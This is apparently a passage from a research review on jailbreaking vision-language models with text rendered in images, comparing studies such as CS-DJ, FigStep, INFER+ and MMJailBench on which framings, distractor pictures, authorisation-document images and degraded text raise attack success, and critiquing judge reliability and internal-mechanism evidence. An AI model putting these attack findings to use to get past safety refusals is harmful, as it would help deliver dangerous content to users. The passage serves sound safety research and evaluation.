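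Putting text in an image can also make a model less likely to do what the text asks, even when the model can read it. The evidence comes from studies of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model is reading for someone else. *Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) gave six models two harmless but conflicting instructions, one typed and one in an image. The models were between 2 and 300 times as likely to follow the typed one, although they followed nearly all image instructions when there was no conflict. The paper treats refusing harmful content and following instructions as separate behaviours, both weaker for images.

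This distinction helps to explain Cisco's results for typed text. An image may weaken a model's refusals, but it may also weaken the jailbreak instructions that accompany the request. Prompts from GCG, which optimises strings of tokens, succeeded on GPT-4o 76.4% of the time as typed text and 4.9% of the time as images. This case may be extreme, because an image of a GCG string doesn't give the model the tokens that GCG optimised.

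In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that larger type and higher resolution each made Qwen3-VL-8B more likely to obey a hidden instruction, in one case by more than 25 percentage points. Obedience again rose with legibility, but their other tests show that legibility isn't enough. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could transcribe 91.1% of one kind of hidden instruction from images but carried out only 37.8%. When they replaced the page images with machine-made transcripts, Qwen3-VL-8B obeyed 41.8% of the instructions of two kinds, compared with 1.1% from the images, even though the transcripts contained errors.

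When text is compressed into images, the choice of which parts to convert therefore matters as much as the resolution. The pxpipe tool leaves recent messages as typed text, so a new harmful request would normally reach the model as text, and Song's result wouldn't directly apply. It does turn system prompts into images, though, and these often contain the operator's rules. If models give less weight to instructions in images, compression might weaken those rules. Zhang and Baroian's group used no system prompt in their conflict test, so it doesn't settle whether this happens.

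## Controlled experiments that change one property at a time

Most of the comparisons so far changed an attack's wording along with its images. In a study from October 2026, Chen and colleagues took 313 harmful requests, kept the wording of each one fixed, and changed only the image around it. They measured six properties of the images: number of tiles, pixel entropy, compressed file size, source of the tiles (photographs, generated scenes, noise or flat colour), share of the canvas taken up by the request's text, and how closely the image matched the request, which they measured with CLIP, an embedding model for images and text.

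They attribute a change in success rate to a property only if it is the only measured property that differs between two versions of an image. If more than one differs, they call the result "jointly attributed" and don't attribute it to any single property. For instance, replacing flat-coloured tiles with photographs changes the entropy, file size and source of the tiles, so they can't tell which of the three mattered.

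The rule can't account for properties the researchers didn't measure. It also excludes a property as a rival explanation if the property and the success rate moved in opposite directions, which assumes that more of the property could only help an attack. If sparse images worked better than dense ones, a fall in density could explain a rise in success. The researchers settled on the rule after collecting their data. Of the 13 comparisons in their main analysis, five remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, and only one of those five could be attributed to a single property under the rule.

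### What attaching an image does

GPT-4o gave harmful answers to four of the requests (1.3%) when they were typed without an image, to none when a harmless, unrelated photograph came with them, and to 89 (28.4%) when they came as CS-DJ images. Both the typed text and the image change between the last two conditions, so the increase isn't the effect of a single property.

The harmless photograph may not be a neutral control either. *The Uncontrolled Variable* found that the extra refusals caused by attaching an image also varied with file properties unrelated to the request. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found that images affected refusals less when the typed request was openly harmful. Five of the ten models tested refused more than 90% of such requests under every image condition. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate, however, fell from 90.7% without an image to 76.9%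 with a harmful one. In about half the cases where it switched from refusing to answering, it mentioned the image first, which suggests that the image changed how it interpreted the request.

### More pictures or more tiles

CS-DJ uses a grid of twelve tiles, nine with distracting pictures and three with the text of the split request. Chen and colleagues filled the nine distractor tiles with crops of one picture, three different pictures or nine different pictures, while keeping the grid, text and file size the same. If separate regions overload a model, the attack should work better with nine different pictures than with crops of one.

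On Gemma-3-4B the success rates were 0.460, 0.460 and 0.454. On Qwen3-VL-8B they were 0.185, 0.208 and 0.220, a rise of 0.035 that could easily be chance (p = 0.25). Results were similar in a smaller test with 120 requests from another collection, where the rate fell by 0.075 on Gemma and rose by 0.042 on Qwen. Neither change was statistically significant. A small effect on Qwen is still possible, since its rate rose in both tests.

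The test varied the number of different pictures, but every version had twelve tiles, so even a precise result of zero wouldn't settle whether the number of tiles matters. Under the study's definition, nine crops of one photograph count as one region, but the model still receives a grid with nine picture tiles.

The researchers had earlier tried to vary only the number of tiles, but when they checked how they had built the images, they found that they had also changed whether the request was visible. The three tiles with the request's text came last in the sequence, so the images with one or four tiles left them out. Going from one tile to four to twelve raised the success rate on Gemma from 0.160 to 0.195 to 0.617. The rate rose from 0.003 to 0.307 on GPT-4o and from 0.118 to 0.821 on GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. Because success rose when the request became visible, these results are not evidence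 about the effect of complexity. A second version with a fixed canvas size had the same flaw.

A proper test would keep the request's text the same size in every image and change only the number of tiles around it. The group has not run this test. They kept the two failed tests in the paper as a record of the mistake. This is useful because a reader who saw only the success rates would have taken them for strong evidence of overload.

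### Flat colours, photographs and white borders

In another experiment, the researchers placed a FigStep image, which is a single block of text, in one cell of a two-by-two grid. They filled the other three with flat colours, random photographs or generated scenes that matched the request. The table gives success rates based on one answer per request and includes a sixth model, InternVL3.5-8B.

| Around the text | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-4B | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | InternVL3.5-8B |
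|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Flat colours | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Random photographs | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Matching scenes | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.36 |

Three of the six models became clearly more vulnerable when something surrounded the text. GPT-4o refused every version, so no effect could be measured. Three plain coloured squares alone account for about half of the rise on Gemma and more than half on InternVL, although they presumably take very little effort to process. The squares also made the text smaller, but that doesn't seem to explain the rise, because Gemma's rate still rose by 0.125 when the researchers kept the text at full size and added a plain surround.

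The size of these effects is less certain than it appears from the table. The total rise on Gemma from no surround to photographs is 0.35, but it was only about 0.18 in a rerun with three answers per request. More answers should make the estimate steadier but shouldn't halve it, so something else may have differed between the runs.

Photographs did better than flat colours in this layout, which is consistent with a theory based on information density, but flat colours did better in the CS-DJ layout. There, the success rate on Gemma was 0.41 with sharp photographs in the nine distractor tiles, 0.55 with the same photographs blurred, and 0.61 with them scrambled until nothing was recognisable. It was 0.58 with flat colours and 0.73 with random noise.

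Yang and colleagues concluded from tests on GPT-4o that only sub-images with more complex information can distract a model effectively. On Gemma, a flat colour worked better than a detailed photograph. Both results may be right, since the two studies used different models, but if so, the effect of detail depends on the model. On Qwen, replacing noise with photographs made no measurable difference (a change of 0.002) when the researchers averaged three answers per request.

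One of the larger differences in the study came from how the photographs were formatted, which none of the measured properties was designed to capture. The original CS-DJ code places each photograph on a white background, while Chen's group forced the photographs into square tiles for their controlled versions. The pictures came from the same pool, but the attack's success rate against Gemma was 0.60 with the white borders and 0.41 without them. White pixels made up 84% of the images with borders and 33% of those without. The original code also resized the photographs differently, so the borders may not explain the whole gap of 0.19.

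The gap appeared only on Gemma; on the other four models in the main comparison, the two constructions differed by 0.05 or less. But on Gemma, white borders, which add no information and no regions, made a bigger difference than the number of different pictures did. Anyone comparing two attacks that use different code to draw their images could mistake such a gap for an effect of complexity.

### Pictures that match the request

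Only one result satisfies the attribution rule, and it concerns how relevant the pictures are to the request. For each request, the researchers generated matching scenes and put them in the nine distractor tiles. They then shuffled the scenes among the requests, so that each request came with scenes made for a different one. This changed only the match between pictures and request. The number of tiles and the source of the pictures stayed the same, and the average entropy and file size hardly changed.

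On Qwen3-VL-8B, shuffling lowered the success rate by 0.119, from 0.232 to 0.113, averaged over three answers per request. Most of the shuffled scenes came from another category of harm, which might have made the model more cautious by adding a second danger. When the researchers shuffled scenes only within a category, the rate still fell by 0.089.

The matching pictures worked best, which fits poorly with the idea that unrelated pictures distract the model from checking a request, since matching pictures should distract it least. But the shuffled scenes were also harmful, so the researchers can't rule out that they caused extra refusals. Qwen refused 63.6% of requests with shuffled scenes, 49.5% with matching ones and 43.8% with unrelated photographs, according to a simple text search of its answers. Separating the two explanations would require a test with harmless generated scenes that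 don't match the request, which the researchers have not yet run.

The effect also does not clearly extend beyond this model and these pictures. The corresponding changes were −0.02 on GPT-4o, −0.06 on Gemma and −0.03 on GLM, none of them statistically significant. The result for Claude is unusable because Anthropic's interface blocked 41.5% of the requests with matching scenes and only 1% of those with shuffled ones. On a second set of requests, the drop on Qwen was 0.06, too small for a test of that size to confirm. Two further checks on Qwen, each with 120 requests and differently generated scenes, gave opposite effects of 0.061 and −0.042.

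These failures to find an effect don't prove that there is none. Chen and colleagues compare the same requests under two conditions, and only the requests whose outcome changes provide information about the effect. With 313 requests, the smallest difference they had an 80% chance of detecting was between 0.06 and 0.10, depending on the model and the comparison. They would usually have missed a real effect of 0.04. They estimate that a new study would need 830 requests to detect an effect of 0.06 reliably.

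### Varying the wording as well

*MMJailBench*, a benchmark from August 2026, varies the wording of the request separately from the image. It combines 272 harmful intents with six ways of framing them (such as a story, an academic analysis or a structure to complete), five kinds of picture and two carriers. The carrier is the form of the instruction, either typed or rendered as an image. Every combination occurs once, which gives

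$$272 \times 6 \times 5 \times 2 = 16{,}320$$

inputs for each model and 261,120 answers from the 16 models tested. GPT-5 judged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as a successful jailbreak.

Average attack success rates ranged from 2.17% on GPT-5 to 78.38% on GLM-4.6V, so an attack can easily look harmless or highly effective depending on which models are tested. The next table shows how much the average over all 16 models changed with each factor, in percent and percentage points.

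| What varied | Lowest average | Highest average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing (6 kinds) | 23.0 | 64.4 | 41.4 |
| Type of harm (18 kinds) | 26.7 | 58.8 | 32.1 |
| Carrier (2 kinds) | 40.6 | 50.7 | 10.1 |
| Picture (5 kinds) | 44.0 | 46.7 | 2.7 |

Framing made the largest difference. The gap in success rate between the best and worst framing ranged from 8.8 percentage points on GPT-5 to 90.8 on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the best succeeded 91.4% of the time and the worst 0.7%. The benchmark has only one template for each kind of framing, so it compares six particular texts and can't establish that stories in general work better than code, for example.

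A difference of 41 points from wording alone is larger than many of the effects that other papers attribute to images. On Qwen3-VL-8B, for example, INFER gained 40 points on MM-SafetyBench by changing the wording and the image together. *MMJailBench* doesn't show that the wording caused that gain, because the best and worst of its six framings were only 15.6 points apart on the same model. But all six are jailbreak framings, with no plainly worded version for comparison, so the effect of adding a framing could be larger.

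*Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence by comparing three-panel comics with the same stories as plain text. The text stories achieved a large share of the comics' success, and on some models they did as well or better. Requests placed on random images, without a story, did much worse. The earlier comics study by Zhang, Yang and colleagues did not test a text version of its stories, so its success rates may also come more from the storytelling than from the panels.

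### What the picture shows

The five kinds of picture in *MMJailBench* are dangerous scenes, work scenes, people in professional roles, identity credentials and authorisation documents. Their average success rates are close together. In a separate comparison, the rate was 34.8% without an image and between 43.2% and 47.7% with one of the five. Blank images, noise and nature photographs raised it by at most 2.2 percentage points.

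Noise has plenty of low-level detail but added only 0.8 points, so the picture's content mattered more than its density. Authorisation documents had the largest effect, at 13.0 points, and the benchmark's developers suggest that such pictures make a request seem legitimate. This is plausible, but the effect varied by model. In the full test, authorisation documents had the highest success rate of the five on eight of the 16 models and the lowest on Gemini 3 Flash.

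Chen's group and *MMJailBench* changed different things. Chen's group found that, on Qwen, pictures matching the request worked better than pictures matching another request. *MMJailBench* compared pictures that had a meaningful connection to the request with pictures that had none, and the connected pictures worked better. Neither study supports the view that irrelevant clutter is what makes an image dangerous, although Chen's group found that noise worked better than matching scenes on Gemma.

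### Success among the requests a model can read

Rendering the instruction as an image lowered the average success rate in *MMJailBench* from 50.7% to 40.6%. Part of the drop could be due to misreading, so the benchmark also reports a conditional attack success rate, which leaves out the misunderstood inputs:

$$\text{CASR} = \frac{N_{\text{success}}}{N - N_{\text{mismatch}}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of inputs and $N_{\text{mismatch}}$ is the number the model misunderstood, for example by copying the text in the image instead of responding to it. If a model misunderstands 30 of 100 requests and answers another 30 harmfully, its conditional rate is 30 out of 70, or 43%, instead of 30%.

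For the instructions in images, the published percentages correspond to about 52,994 successes and 5,405 misunderstandings among 130,560 inputs:

$$\text{CASR} = \frac{52{,}994}{130{,}560 - 5{,}405} = \frac{52{,}994}{125{,}155} \approx 42.3\%$$

For typed instructions, only 0.37% of the inputs were misunderstood, and the rate among the rest is 50.9%. Excluding misunderstood inputs shrinks the gap between typed and pictured instructions from 10.1 points to 8.5, so obvious misreading explains only a small part of it.

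The conditional rate can be too low because the judge identifies misunderstandings from the model's answer, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model understood every word or only noticed that something was wrong. If a model misreads a request and refuses it, the refusal probably stays in the denominator. The rate is also less useful when images are very hard to read, because the requests that a model still understands may be the shorter or more predictable ones.

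The effect of the carrier, meaning whether instructions were typed or pictured, differs between models. It changed the success rate by 0.8 points on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 50.5 points on LLaVA-OneVision-1.5, the only model on which it mattered more than framing. Typed instructions succeeded more often by an average of 10.1 points, but pictured instructions must have done better on some models, because the average gap, ignoring direction, was 13.3 points.

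These results seem to conflict with FigStep's, possibly because *MMJailBench* puts both the jailbreak framing and the request in the image. The framing may be less effective there, as the jailbreak prompts in Cisco's test seemed to be. FigStep still uses a typed prompt to tell the model what to do with the image.

### How reliable are the judges?

All of these rates depend on a judge model. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o mini with the StrongREJECT rubric, and a human annotator checked 250 of its verdicts. The human agreed with 80.0% of them. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

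$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The study reports a kappa of 0.594, which implies a $p_e$ of about 0.507:

$$\kappa \approx \frac{0.800 - 0.507}{1 - 0.507} \approx 0.594$$

The judge achieved about 59% of the possible improvement over chance agreement. Agreement would probably be higher on a random sample, because the researchers deliberately included many answers with scores near the threshold for success.

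People might not do much better. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026), two human annotators labelled 288 answers and agreed with each other on 76.0% of them, while the judge model agreed with each of them on just over 81%. The paper presents this as evidence that its judge is reliable, but it could also mean that harmful and harmless answers are hard to tell apart. Chen's group had only one annotator, so they couldn't measure how much people disagree.

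Errors that affect every condition equally largely cancel out in a comparison, but the errors in Chen's study did not cancel out completely. The researchers estimate that human labels would raise the success rate on plain FigStep images by 0.072 and lower the rate with photographs around the text by 0.034, which would cut the difference between the two conditions by 0.106. The increase from flat colours to photographs, estimated at only 0.070 from three answers per request, would shrink by 0.050. These corrections are rough because they come from about 60 labelled answers per condition.

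The gap between this judge and the one from outside OpenAI's family also depended on what surrounded the text. It reached 0.18 but was only about 0.02 for plain FigStep images. With the second judge, shuffled scenes still lowered the success rate on Qwen, but by 0.208 instead of 0.119. On GPT-4o, success rates for FigStep and its variants were 0.05 to 0.10 with the second judge and zero with the first. The direction of these results is the same with both judges, but their exact sizes depend on the judge.

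*MMJailBench* reports much better agreement. GPT-5's scores had a weighted kappa of 0.97 with human experts' scores, and the overall success rates differed by only 0.3 points. But weighted kappa gives small disagreements little weight. On a five-point scale with quadratic weights, a disagreement between 3 and 4 counts one sixteenth as much as one between 1 and 5, even though it decides whether an answer is a success. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with Chen's 0.594. GPT-5 also judged its own answers, which could have biased its result, the lowest in the benchmark.

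A judge that works well on one model may not work well on another. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn jailbreaks, found especially low agreement between GPT-4.1 mini and human annotators on answers from DeepSeek and Qwen3 models. It also found that Llama Guard classified many harmless answers as unsafe. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that a judge's reliability depends on the combination of attack and model, so checking each separately isn't enough. Since Zhang and colleagues used Llama Guard as the main judge of INFER and INFER+, the absolute success rates they report may well be too high, as the TVPI anomaly already suggested.

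### Differences that are too small to trust

The detectable difference shrinks with the square root of the number of requests. If a similar share of requests changes outcome between the two conditions, Chen's figures for 313 requests can be converted to a study with $n$ requests:

$$d_n \approx d_{313} \times \sqrt{\frac{313}{n}}$$

The table applies this to results from the other studies. Differences are in percentage points. The last column is a rough guide because the studies used different models, attacks and ways of counting attempts.

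| Comparison | Observed difference | Requests | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual and text cipher, four of six models, five attempts | 0.6 to 2.5 | 159 | 8 to 14 |
| INFER+ with and without its repeated layout | 1.4 to 5.3 | 858 | 4 to 6 |
| Best and largest font in Cisco's test | 1.0 to 3.6 | 1,000 | 3 to 6 |
| Four clips and one clip, three of four models | 0.8 to 1.3 | 1,460 | 3 to 5 |
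| Text-DJ with and without distractors, two smaller models | 17.6 to 25.5 | 750 | 4 to 6 |
| Degraded and sharp text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.9 | 770 | 4 to 6 |

The first four rows cover several claims that a particular visual property helps an attack. Most of the differences are small enough that a study of that size would often miss them or could produce them by chance. The repeated layout in INFER+ is borderline because its effect exceeds 5 points on two of the five models. Chance can't plausibly explain the differences in the last two rows, but whether processing load explains them remains open.

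A larger sample doesn't correct a biased judge. If two judges can differ by 18 points on one condition and by 2 on another, even a 10-point difference between conditions needs a second judge or a human check. For Song's result on Claude, human experts settled the cases on which the three judges disagreed. Neither a second judge nor a human has checked the effect of INFER+'s layout, because the researchers ran their second judge only on the complete attack.

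## Measurements inside the models

Degrading the text in an image made Claude Sonnet 4.5 far more likely to answer harmful requests, but success rates can't show why the model stopped refusing. With open models, researchers can look for the reason in the token probabilities, the attention weights and the vectors each layer produces. Several groups have done this, and their results are compatible with overload, but none shows that a model ran out of any capacity.

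### What could run out

The overload hypothesis is that decoding an input and checking it for harm draw on the same limited resource, and that some inputs take so much of it to decode that too little is left for the check. Zhang and colleagues think cross-modal processing uses up this resource. Song and colleagues attribute the overload to recognizing degraded characters, and compare it to a pun whose wording takes so much effort to work out that the listener misses what it implies.

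The comparison with a listener is imperfect. Every token passes through the same layers, so a model performs as much computation on a sharp page as on a blurred one of the same size. If a model runs short of something other than computation, it could be attention, because the weights that a token gives to other tokens add up to 1 in each attention operation, and more for one token means less for the rest. It could also be depth, because the number of layers is fixed, and a model that needs many of them to work out the words has few left to act on their meaning.

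### Explanations that don't need a shared resource

Under mismatched generalisation, the model refuses less because its safety training covered images less well than typed text. In the *PolyJailbreak* paper, Wang and colleagues add that training a language model to process images can damage the refusals it has learned. They compared the language model Vicuna-7B with LLaVA-1.5-7B, which its developers made by training Vicuna further. Given 400 harmful requests as typed text, LLaVA gave harmful answers to 45.0% and Vicuna to 36.5%. The gap was smaller when the request followed an invented conversation. The rates were 21.25% for LLaVA and 18.5% for Vicuna after a harmless conversation, and 38.75% and 31.5% after a harmful one.

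None of these tests included an image to decode, so decoding load can't explain the difference. But further training on harmless text might have done the same damage, and the comparison doesn't include a model trained that way. Attacks can also work without this damage. The extra attention layers in Llama 3.2-Vision leave the original language model unchanged, according to Wang and colleagues, but INFER still succeeded on most requests to the vision-language model.

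A model may also recognise the harmful meaning too late to refuse. Song and colleagues cite research that places the refusal mechanism mainly in the early layers of a language model, and other research in which degraded images lost fine detail in the early layers and regained their meaning only in later ones. If both findings are right, a harmful request could pass the refusal mechanism before the model has processed its meaning. Song's group treat this as a form of overload, but the meaning could emerge late without using capacity that the refusal mechanism needs.

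Wording and pictures may also matter for reasons other than how hard they are to process. Framing had the largest effect in *MMJailBench*. On Qwen3-VL-8B, Chen and colleagues found that pictures matching the request worked better than shuffled ones, although both are presumably about equally hard to process.

### How certain is the first token?

Zhang's group compared simple and complex versions of requests from MM-SafetyBench and HADES on Qwen2-VL, InternVL2 and Llama 3.2-Vision. The simple version consisted of the typed harmful request and a picture with a blank strip below it. In the complex version, the typed request was reworded and the strip contained the harmful keywords. The images were the same size in both versions, so the number of image tokens didn't change.

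The models refused the complex versions less often. The researchers then took the requests that a model still refused and calculated the entropy of its first token:

$$H(v,t) = -\sum_{w} \pi(w \mid v,t)\,\ln \pi(w \mid v,t)$$

Here $\pi(w \mid v,t)$ is the probability that the model gives to token $w$ after processing the image $v$ and the text $t$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose that only two openings are possible, "I" for a refusal and "To" for an answer. If their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is

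$$-(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33 \text{ nats}$$

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, it is about 0.67 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two options.

Qwen2-VL's refusals of complex versions tended to have higher entropy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model was less confident in these refusals and hypothesise that even more complexity could stop it from refusing altogether.

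Entropy is an awkward measure of this kind of confidence because it does not depend on which tokens are likely. A model that assigns a probability of 0.6 to "I" and 0.4 to "Sorry" also has an entropy of 0.67 nats, but it will almost certainly refuse. A model that assigns 0.1 to "I" and 0.9 to "To" will probably answer, but it has the same entropy as the firm refusal in the example. The total probability of all refusal openings would be more informative.

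The drop in confidence may well be real, but it doesn't favour overload over the other explanations. A model would also be less certain if its safety training didn't cover words in images, or if the harmful words were removed from the typed text.

### Blocking information from the image

Attention knockout is a way to test whether a model uses a particular piece of information. Zhang and colleagues adapted it from research on how language models recall facts. They choose a set of source tokens $S$ and a set of target tokens $T$, and change the attention mask in one layer so that nothing can pass from the sources to the targets:

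$$M_{i,j} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } j > i, \text{ or if } j \in S \text{ and } i \in T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first condition is ordinary causal attention, and the second is the added block. The researchers then compare the probability of the original refusal token before and after blocking. They call the relative drop the Refusal Contribution Index:

$$\text{RCI} = \frac{p_{\text{before}} - p_{\text{after}}}{p_{\text{before}}}$$

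If blocking lowers the probability of "I" from 0.80 to 0.60, the index is 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. An index of zero means the blocked information made no difference, and a negative index means the refusal became more likely without it.

Zhang's group blocked two routes to the typed text, one from the picture and one from the strip. On Qwen2-VL, both routes had a higher index in the complex versions, and the increase was larger for the strip. InternVL2 showed a similar pattern. On Llama 3.2-Vision, INFER+ prompts had a higher index than the complex versions. The group interprets these increases as more intense cross-modal processing, which it says overloads the model.

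But a high index means that information from the image *helped* the model refuse. Blocking the strip should have little effect in the simple version, where it is blank, but in the complex version it hides the harmful keywords. Any model that reads the keywords and refuses because of them will have a high index, even if they were easy to read. For these requests, the result is evidence that the safety check worked.

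The researchers also calculated the index only for requests that the model refused, whereas the overload hypothesis is about requests that it answered. On Llama 3.2-Vision, INFER+ failed on only 51 of the 686 HADES requests, although the dense prompt by itself may have failed on more. The requests that a model still refuses in a complex form may have the most obvious harmful content in the image, and this selection alone would raise the index.

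Another problem is that the index divides by the original probability, so the same absolute drop produces a higher index when the model was less certain to begin with. A fall from 0.80 to 0.60 gives an index of 0.25, while a fall from 0.40 to 0.20 gives 0.50. Complex prompts tend to produce less certain refusals, so their index could rise even if the image contributed no more than before.

The two routes aren't fully separate either. The strip is below the picture, so its tokens come later in the sequence and can carry information from the picture's tokens. Blocking the strip may therefore remove some information about the picture too. Because the block applies to one layer at a time, the blocked information may still reach the text through other layers, which would make the index too low.

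Neither entropy nor the index measures how much capacity a model has used or has left. A model could rely heavily on an image and still have plenty of capacity left.

### Choosing inputs by their entropy

Zhang and colleagues used first-token entropy on a surrogate model to choose among versions of INFER+. During the search, entropy correlated with both the success rate and the average index. They present these correlations as evidence that overload is a key mechanism behind INFER+.

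Entropy and success would probably correlate somewhat under any explanation, because answers have more varied openings than refusals, and the entropy of the first token should therefore rise as a model goes from refusing to answering. The published algorithm does not exclude answered requests, so the entropy it maximises may partly measure how many requests the model has already begun to answer.

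The search changed the written rules as well as the visual load. A rule about the answer's format can raise the entropy by making new openings more likely, without making the image harder to process. Correlations between entropy and the index may also come partly from division by a smaller probability.

Choosing inputs by entropy gave only a small gain over random settings on every open model except Qwen3-VL, which suggests that high entropy is not a good sign of whatever makes INFER+ work. A more convincing test would keep the wording fixed, raise the visual load in steps and measure the probability that a response opens with a refusal for every request, including those the model answers.

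### Probing for harm layer by layer

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal vectors to find out what information they contain. Song's group trained a separate one for each layer $l$, using the vector $h$ of the last token:

$$p^{(l)} = \sigma\big(W^{(l)} h^{(l)} + b^{(l)}\big)$$

The probe learns the weights $W$ and the constant $b$, and the function $\sigma$ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. A text scoring above 0.5 counts as harmful. The data were 120 harmful and 120 harmless typed texts, a fifth of them set aside for testing. The researchers then applied the probes, without retraining, to images of text.

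The probes could already distinguish sharp images of harmful text from harmless inputs in the early layers. At the resolutions where attacks worked best, the images resembled harmless inputs in those layers, and the probes could tell them apart only in deeper ones. Song and colleagues infer that deciphering the text had "monopolized" the early layers, which let the requests get past the safety check.

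The delay is direct evidence that the model recognizes harm late, but not that reading and safety compete for resources. If a model needs more layers to work out what blurred text says, all of the text's meaning should appear late. A second set of probes could test this by sorting harmless text by topic, such as recipes and sports reports. If topic appeared as late as harm does, there would be no reason to think that reading had taken resources from the safety check, because the model would not yet have worked out what the text said. If harm appeared later than other kinds of meaning, that would be better evidence for Song's explanation.

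The probes may also have detected something other than harm. Typed and pictured text may differ in the early layers regardless of content, so a probe trained only on typed text might classify sharp images as harmful whatever text they contain. The obvious control is harmless text in both sharp and degraded images, but the paper doesn't make clear whether its harmless comparison inputs were images.

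Song's group say they took the vector from the last token of the model's *response*. If that is accurate, the model had already refused or answered by then, and the probes may partly detect which it did. Sharp images led to more refusals than degraded ones on most of the models tested, so some of the measured difference between the two could be a result of refusing rather than its cause. The paper doesn't name the probed model, which makes this harder to check.

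Even a reliable probe shows only that a layer contains information about harm. To test whether the model uses that information to refuse, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the response changes.

### Does a t-SNE plot rule out unfamiliarity?

Song and colleagues also argue against the explanation that degraded images are out of distribution. They used t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional vectors as points on a plane, to plot the vectors that Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking produced for images at different resolutions. The illegible images formed their own clusters, while the degraded but readable ones were mixed in with sharper images. The researchers take this overlap to refute the out-of-distribution explanation.

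Overlap is one of the less reliable features of such a plot. t-SNE arranges the points to minimise

$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

where $p_{ij}$ expresses how close two inputs are in the original space and $q_{ij}$ how close their points are on the plane. Separating true neighbours is costly because $p_{ij}$ is large. When two inputs are far apart in the original space, $p_{ij}$ is small, so placing them side by side costs little. A plot can therefore mix inputs that the model represents quite differently. Song's own probes suggest that this may have happened, since they found a difference between degraded and sharp images in the early layers.

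A more accurate plot wouldn't show which explanation is right either, because both predict that readable images will be closer to sharp ones than to illegible ones. The out-of-distribution explanation is that degraded text falls outside the model's *safety training*, not that the model can't process it.

The sharper images are also a poor reference point. Qwen3-VL-32B gave harmful answers to 67.0% and 62.7% of requests at the two higher resolutions in the plot, so an image's similarity to the sharper ones doesn't show that it is within the range the model's safety training covers.

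### Do distractors take attention from the request?

Chen and colleagues tested whether the pictures in an image compete with the request for attention, which is a more specific version of overload. They tested Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-4B with 313 requests in the CS-DJ layout. Three of the layout's twelve tiles contain the request's text, so those tiles would receive 0.25 of the attention to the image if it were spread evenly.

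On Qwen, the text tiles received between 0.39 and 0.47 of the attention, well above an even share. Shuffling the matching scenes among requests cut the success rate by 0.119 but changed the text's share of attention by only 0.0017. On Gemma, the text's share stayed between 0.243 and 0.256 with every kind of distractor, while the success rate ranged from 0.41 with photographs to 0.73 with noise.

If noise worked on Gemma by drawing attention away from the request, the request's share of attention should have been clearly lower with noise than with photographs. The result is good evidence against that mechanism in these two models, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of overload. Every image had twelve tiles, so the test didn't measure the effect of a more crowded layout. The overall share can also mask changes in a few attention heads (the parallel attention operations within a layer), and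 it can't distinguish reading the request from checking it, since both require attention to the same words.

Chen's group made a second internal measurement, of how closely each model thought an image matched its request. They asked the model whether the two were related and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

$$\ln P(\text{yes}) - \ln P(\text{no})$$

On Gemma, the average was 2.51 for images with noise tiles and 2.09 for images with matching scenes. On Qwen, the averages were −2.08 and −2.28. The researchers consider the measure too noisy to use. It may also measure the wrong thing, because every image contains the text of the request, so "yes" would be a reasonable answer even when the other tiles show only noise.

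### Authorisation documents in Gemma

*MMJailBench* looks for internal signs of a framing effect in Gemma-3-12B. It compares pictures of authorisation documents with pictures of dangerous scenes, using the vector from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. The vectors for the two kinds of picture moved further apart in deeper layers, with the sharpest increase at layer 42. The paper also fits a direction from "danger" to "authority" on one set of samples, and new pairs of pictures differed along it in all nine areas of harm. At layer 42, the model also gave less attention to both the image and the words for the harmful task when the picture was an authorisation document.

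A direction that separates documents from dangerous scenes in one sample will usually separate them in another, just as a direction fitted to cats and dogs would work on new cats and dogs. The direction needn't have anything to do with refusing, so the paper overstates this result when it describes it as an internal explanation for why authority-related pictures make models more vulnerable.

The samples came from a subset in which authorisation documents were prominent. In the full benchmark, the choice of picture changed this model's success rate by at most 7.0 points. Comparing refused and answered requests that had the same kind of picture would show more directly whether the difference in the vectors predicts refusals.

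The attention result fits poorly with a simple account of load. Zhang's group associates weaker refusals with a larger contribution from the image, but in Gemma, the pictures that are supposed to weaken refusals received less attention. The two measurements aren't equivalent, since a token can receive little attention and still affect the answer, but they don't support a single description of an overloaded model.

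### Interventions that would separate the explanations

A small change to Zhang's knockout test would make it a test of overload. The researchers could type the whole harmful request in plain words and fill the strip with a dense page of harmless text, along with a hard, unrelated question about that page. The strip would add work without adding evidence of harm. If the work weakens the check, the model should refuse less often than with an easy question about the same page, and blocking the strip should make refusal more likely, giving a negative Refusal Contribution Index. If the index stayed near zero and refusals didn't change, overload would be a poor explanation, at least for that amount of work.

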